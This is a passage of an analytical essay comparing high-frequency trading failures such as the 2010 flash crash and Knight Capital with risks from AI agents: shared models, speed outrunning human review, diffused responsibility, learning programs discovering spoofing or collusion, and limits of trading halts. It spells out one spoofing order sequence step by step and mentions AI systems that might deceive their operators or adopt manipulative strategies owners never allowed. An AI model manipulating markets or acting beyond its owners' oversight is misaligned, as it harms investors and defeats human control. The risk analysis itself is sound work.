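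Shared models could make the problem worse. *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024) describes a warning from Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, that investigators might one day trace a financial crisis to a single model or data supplier that many firms had relied on.

Frazier gives an example of a smaller failure from 2024, when a typing error led the ride-hailing company Lyft to forecast that a measure of profitability would rise by 500 basis points instead of 50. Trading programs quickly bought the shares, and the price rose 60 per cent in a few hours of after-hours trading before people noticed the mistake. Frazier does not identify the programs, but they presumably included some that read company news. The programs all had the same wrong number, and buying was a reasonable response to it.

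### People can't step in quickly enough

Chesterman worries that programs can act so quickly that people can't stop them once something goes wrong. Hammond and colleagues expect more instability wherever there are more fast-moving AI agents. Bostrom thinks advanced AI will need safety measures like the five-second trading pause in 2010, which worked because the exchange had installed it in advance and it needed nobody's approval.

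This is clearly right for crashes that last less than a second. It explains less about Knight and Citigroup, where the programs traded for many minutes and staff overlooked the warnings.

### Nobody is clearly responsible

When many firms' programs cause harm together, it is hard to decide who should be held responsible. Hammond and colleagues call this "accountability diffusion" and list it among the ethical problems of systems with many agents. They recommend research on moral and legal responsibility for harm that no single AI system caused.

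Regulators could fine Knight and Citigroup because each failure began inside one firm. But after the 2010 crash, a commissioner concluded that there was no single culprit, and the later case against Navinder Sarao did not settle how much he had contributed to the crash.

Learning programs would make this harder. Goldstein (2026), one of the economists behind the experiments in which programs learned to collude, argues that such programs may reach a collusive outcome without any intent. He thinks competition rules may need to change when the traders aren't human. A court can ask what a human trader meant by an email, but with a learning program there may be no email or plan to examine.

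### A program could learn to manipulate the market

The argument closest to the usual worries about advanced AI is about trading agents that learn. In Davey's article, Wellman says trading agents are hard to control because they are extremely fast, they act independently, they adapt, and firms can easily copy them. Fixed-rule HFT programs share most of these features but don't adapt by themselves. A program that learns could find a profitable strategy that its owner never considered and would not have allowed.

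Wellman's slides rank what a program that hunts for arbitrage might do, from the least to the most aggressive:

1. search for price differences that already exist
2. move prices to make the differences bigger, for example by spoofing
3. create new differences, for example by inventing financial instruments or deliberately splitting up a market
4. maliciously subvert the market

The slides include a case of spoofing from the records of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The trader, Michael Coscia, placed an order to buy 17 lots (the unit of trade) at 115.86. Over the next quarter of a second, he placed three orders to sell a total of 261 lots just above that price. Someone sold him the 17 lots, and he cancelled the sell orders. He then did the same in reverse, with orders to buy 309 lots, and sold his 17 lots at 115.88. The cycle took 609 milliseconds, about as long as an adult needs to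 choose between two buttons.

A person chose that strategy, and Wellman wanted to know whether a program could discover it. His team built a simulated market to study when spoofing works, and found that a spoofer could mislead traders that learned from the orders waiting in the book. In 2016, he still considered it an open question whether programs could learn to spoof. The more recent simulations in which AI speculators exploited trend-chasing investors suggest that programs can learn some forms of manipulation, but nobody has shown that a program has taught itself to do this in a real market.

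### The programs have no goals of their own

Bostrom gives the clearest reason to treat HFT separately from the larger fears about AI. The programs of 2010 were not trying to outwit anyone and had no plans that people could obstruct. A program that sells 9 per cent of trading volume won't hide its orders from its owner or resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to.

Hammond and colleagues offer a partial reply by suggesting that a group of simple programs can behave as if it had a goal that none of its members has, much as a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could plan. But they know of no case among advanced AI agents, and of none that poses an obvious risk. The 2010 crash had an outcome that nobody wanted, but it isn't an example either, because describing the market as wanting lower prices would not have helped anyone predict the recovery.

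This objection is strong against treating HFT as a small version of superintelligence, but much weaker against the arguments about competition, interaction and speed, which don't depend on programs having desires.

### The losses were limited

Chesterman writes that the market reversed half the losses from the 2010 flash crash within 90 seconds and that most shares were back at their earlier prices by 3 p.m. The Dow closed 3.2 per cent down, which he likens to a correction rather than a catastrophe. He still regards the speed of fast trading systems as a serious problem for the law.

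Hammond and colleagues put the fall at $1 trillion, which makes it sound worse than it was because that figure includes shares that nobody sold. An investor who did nothing for half an hour lost very little.

People who sold at the bottom could lose a great deal. A summary of a discussion at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center mentions a librarian who lost half of her retirement savings in three minutes. The story is second-hand and lacks details, but it shows how an average can hide large individual losses. The participants in the discussion were surprised that flash crashes don't happen more often.

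Exchanges could also undo some of the damage. Borch, who studies algorithmic finance, recounts that they cancelled many of the 2010 trades at absurd prices as "clearly erroneous". The ability to cancel trades and halt trading is a good reason to worry less about HFT than about systems whose actions are permanent. That conclusion is an inference from how markets work rather than a named critic's view.

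A future crash might not be so mild, and Gensler expected reliance on the same few models to cause a full financial crisis one day. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose view Frazier reports, accepts that a few dominant models could cause a selling spiral, but he thinks the number of models will grow and that firms will earn more by using models that differ from their rivals'.

Cowen's argument depends on firms choosing different models. A firm whose model reads a central bank statement better than its rivals' models has a reason to keep that model private. But a firm that only wants a cheap and reliable model may well pick the market leader, and British firms already get much of their model access from three suppliers. Even models that differ in design may be trained on much the same data.

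### Regulators already have rules

Unlike many AI systems, trading firms have a regulator with detailed powers over them. Chesterman lists EU rules that require traders to disclose how their algorithms work and who controls them. Germany also requires firms to mark every order generated by an algorithm and identify the algorithm.

In comments that Frazier cites, James Tierney, Kyle Langvardt and Ben Edwards also noted that existing American law, if stretched, might already cover much of what the SEC proposed in a 2023 rule on firms' use of predictive software. However, the proposal was about firms putting their own interests ahead of their clients', so we can infer little from it about whether existing law can prevent a crash.

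Regulators may be unable to keep up with fast trading. Wellman told Davey in 2017 that agencies such as the SEC were "really outgunned" on technology and lacked the expertise to follow the industry. Chesterman concludes that trading halts and similar measures probably won't solve all the problems that fast AI systems create. So although regulators' authority over trading is a good reason for AI safety researchers not to take the problem over, it doesn't justify ignoring it.

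### What carries over to other AI systems?

The features that caused trouble in trading carry over to other AI systems better than the features that limited the damage. The table compares fixed-rule HFT with AI agents that can do many kinds of work, such as writing software and sending emails. The comparison is an inference from the cases, and none of the writers above presents it this way.

| Feature | Fixed-rule HFT | More general AI agents | Does it carry over? |
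|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Reacts in nanoseconds | Often need seconds, but can work without a break | Partly |
| Interaction | Only through orders and prices | Through messages, files, purchases and other actions | Yes, with more ways to go wrong |
| Opacity | The firm can read the rules, but outsiders can't | Even the developer may not know why an agent acted | Yes, and the problem is harder |
| Reversibility | Exchanges can cancel some trades | Nobody can recall leaked data | Much less |
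| A central place to halt | The exchange | Often none | Rarely |

AI agents can act faster than people can supervise them without being as fast as HFT programs. If a thousand agents each take one action a minute, a person who needs a minute to review an action can check only one in a thousand. Hammond and colleagues also cite mathematical models in which a mostly slow system with a few fast parts can suddenly change its behaviour, though they aren't sure how well such models describe the real world.

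The analogy is strongest on how systems interact, but it understates the difficulty because a trading program can do little more than send, change or cancel an order. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which learning programs become more likely to behave chaotically as their number grows, so that a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different result. Hammond and colleagues have not seen this in the most advanced AI systems, and most of the research uses small, abstract games.

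Opacity has different causes in trading and AI. Knight's engineers could have read the faulty code if they had known where to look, and outsiders knew little mostly because trading firms keep their methods secret. Frazier describes an idea from the economist Andrew Lo for getting around that secrecy, in which firms would send encrypted reports of their activities to a regulator. The regulator could see the overall pattern without learning which firm was doing what. This might reveal that too many firms were about to sell the same thing, but it wouldn't explain why a learning agent was selling.

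The German order labels are a more promising model for AI safety. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving each AI agent a unique identifier so that others can judge it by its record. Financial regulators have experience with a similar scheme, but it would be harder to enforce for AI agents, because an exchange can refuse an unlabelled order, while an agent on the open internet can deal with people who don't ask for a label.

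Trading halts are harder to copy for other AI systems. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could pause groups of AI systems that behave strangely, return them to earlier strategies, or limit how many of them interact, but someone would need the power to do this. A company that supplies a model could cut off access to it, but could not stop copies of an openly available model from running on other people's computers.

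A pause also has to give someone time to do something useful. Chesterman notes that trading halts were originally meant to let panicking people calm down and think. Programs don't panic, and if AI agents resumed after a pause with the same instructions and the same information, they would probably carry on as before.

Drawing lessons from trading failures also requires accurate accounts of them. Davey blames Knight's loss on a single line of code that activated testing software. The SEC found that an old function had been left on a server that missed an update, and that staff had no plan for stopping it. Davey's account suggests that better programmers would have prevented the loss, but based on the SEC's findings, warnings and emergency procedures mattered at least as much.

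Frazier credits people with the market's recovery in 2010, whereas Bostrom credits the automatic pause. The timing of the recovery supports Bostrom's explanation for the futures market, but people may have mattered more in individual shares, where some market makers had gone back to trading by hand.

Wellman treats today's trading agents as practice for more advanced AI. He told Davey that regulating them now might teach people lessons to apply "when the superintelligence comes along". It seems reasonable to hope for useful lessons about monitoring, testing and automatic limits. There is less reason to hope for lessons about systems that might deceive the people who run them, because fixed-rule HFT programs have never posed that problem.

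### Could there be a "flash war"?

In the military version of the analogy, two countries' automated weapons react to each other so quickly that a small incident becomes a war before leaders can intervene. Hammond and colleagues mention battlefields as a place where feedback between agents could be dangerous, but their examples involve individual systems, not a chain of reactions like the one in the 2010 flash crash.

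An automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane during the Iraq war in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system and decided to trust it. A minute is a long time in HFT, so speed alone doesn't explain the mistake. As at Citigroup, where a trader dismissed hundreds of warnings at once, having a person in charge didn't guarantee a careful decision.

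The features that made trading failures milder are missing in war. Nobody can cancel a missile strike after the fact, as exchanges can cancel trades, and no authority has the power to halt both armies. Countries may even have a reason to prevent human intervention. Hammond and colleagues point out that a threat of automatic retaliation can be more believable when no human can call it off, which is why the Soviet Union built a system to ensure a nuclear launch even if its leaders were dead.
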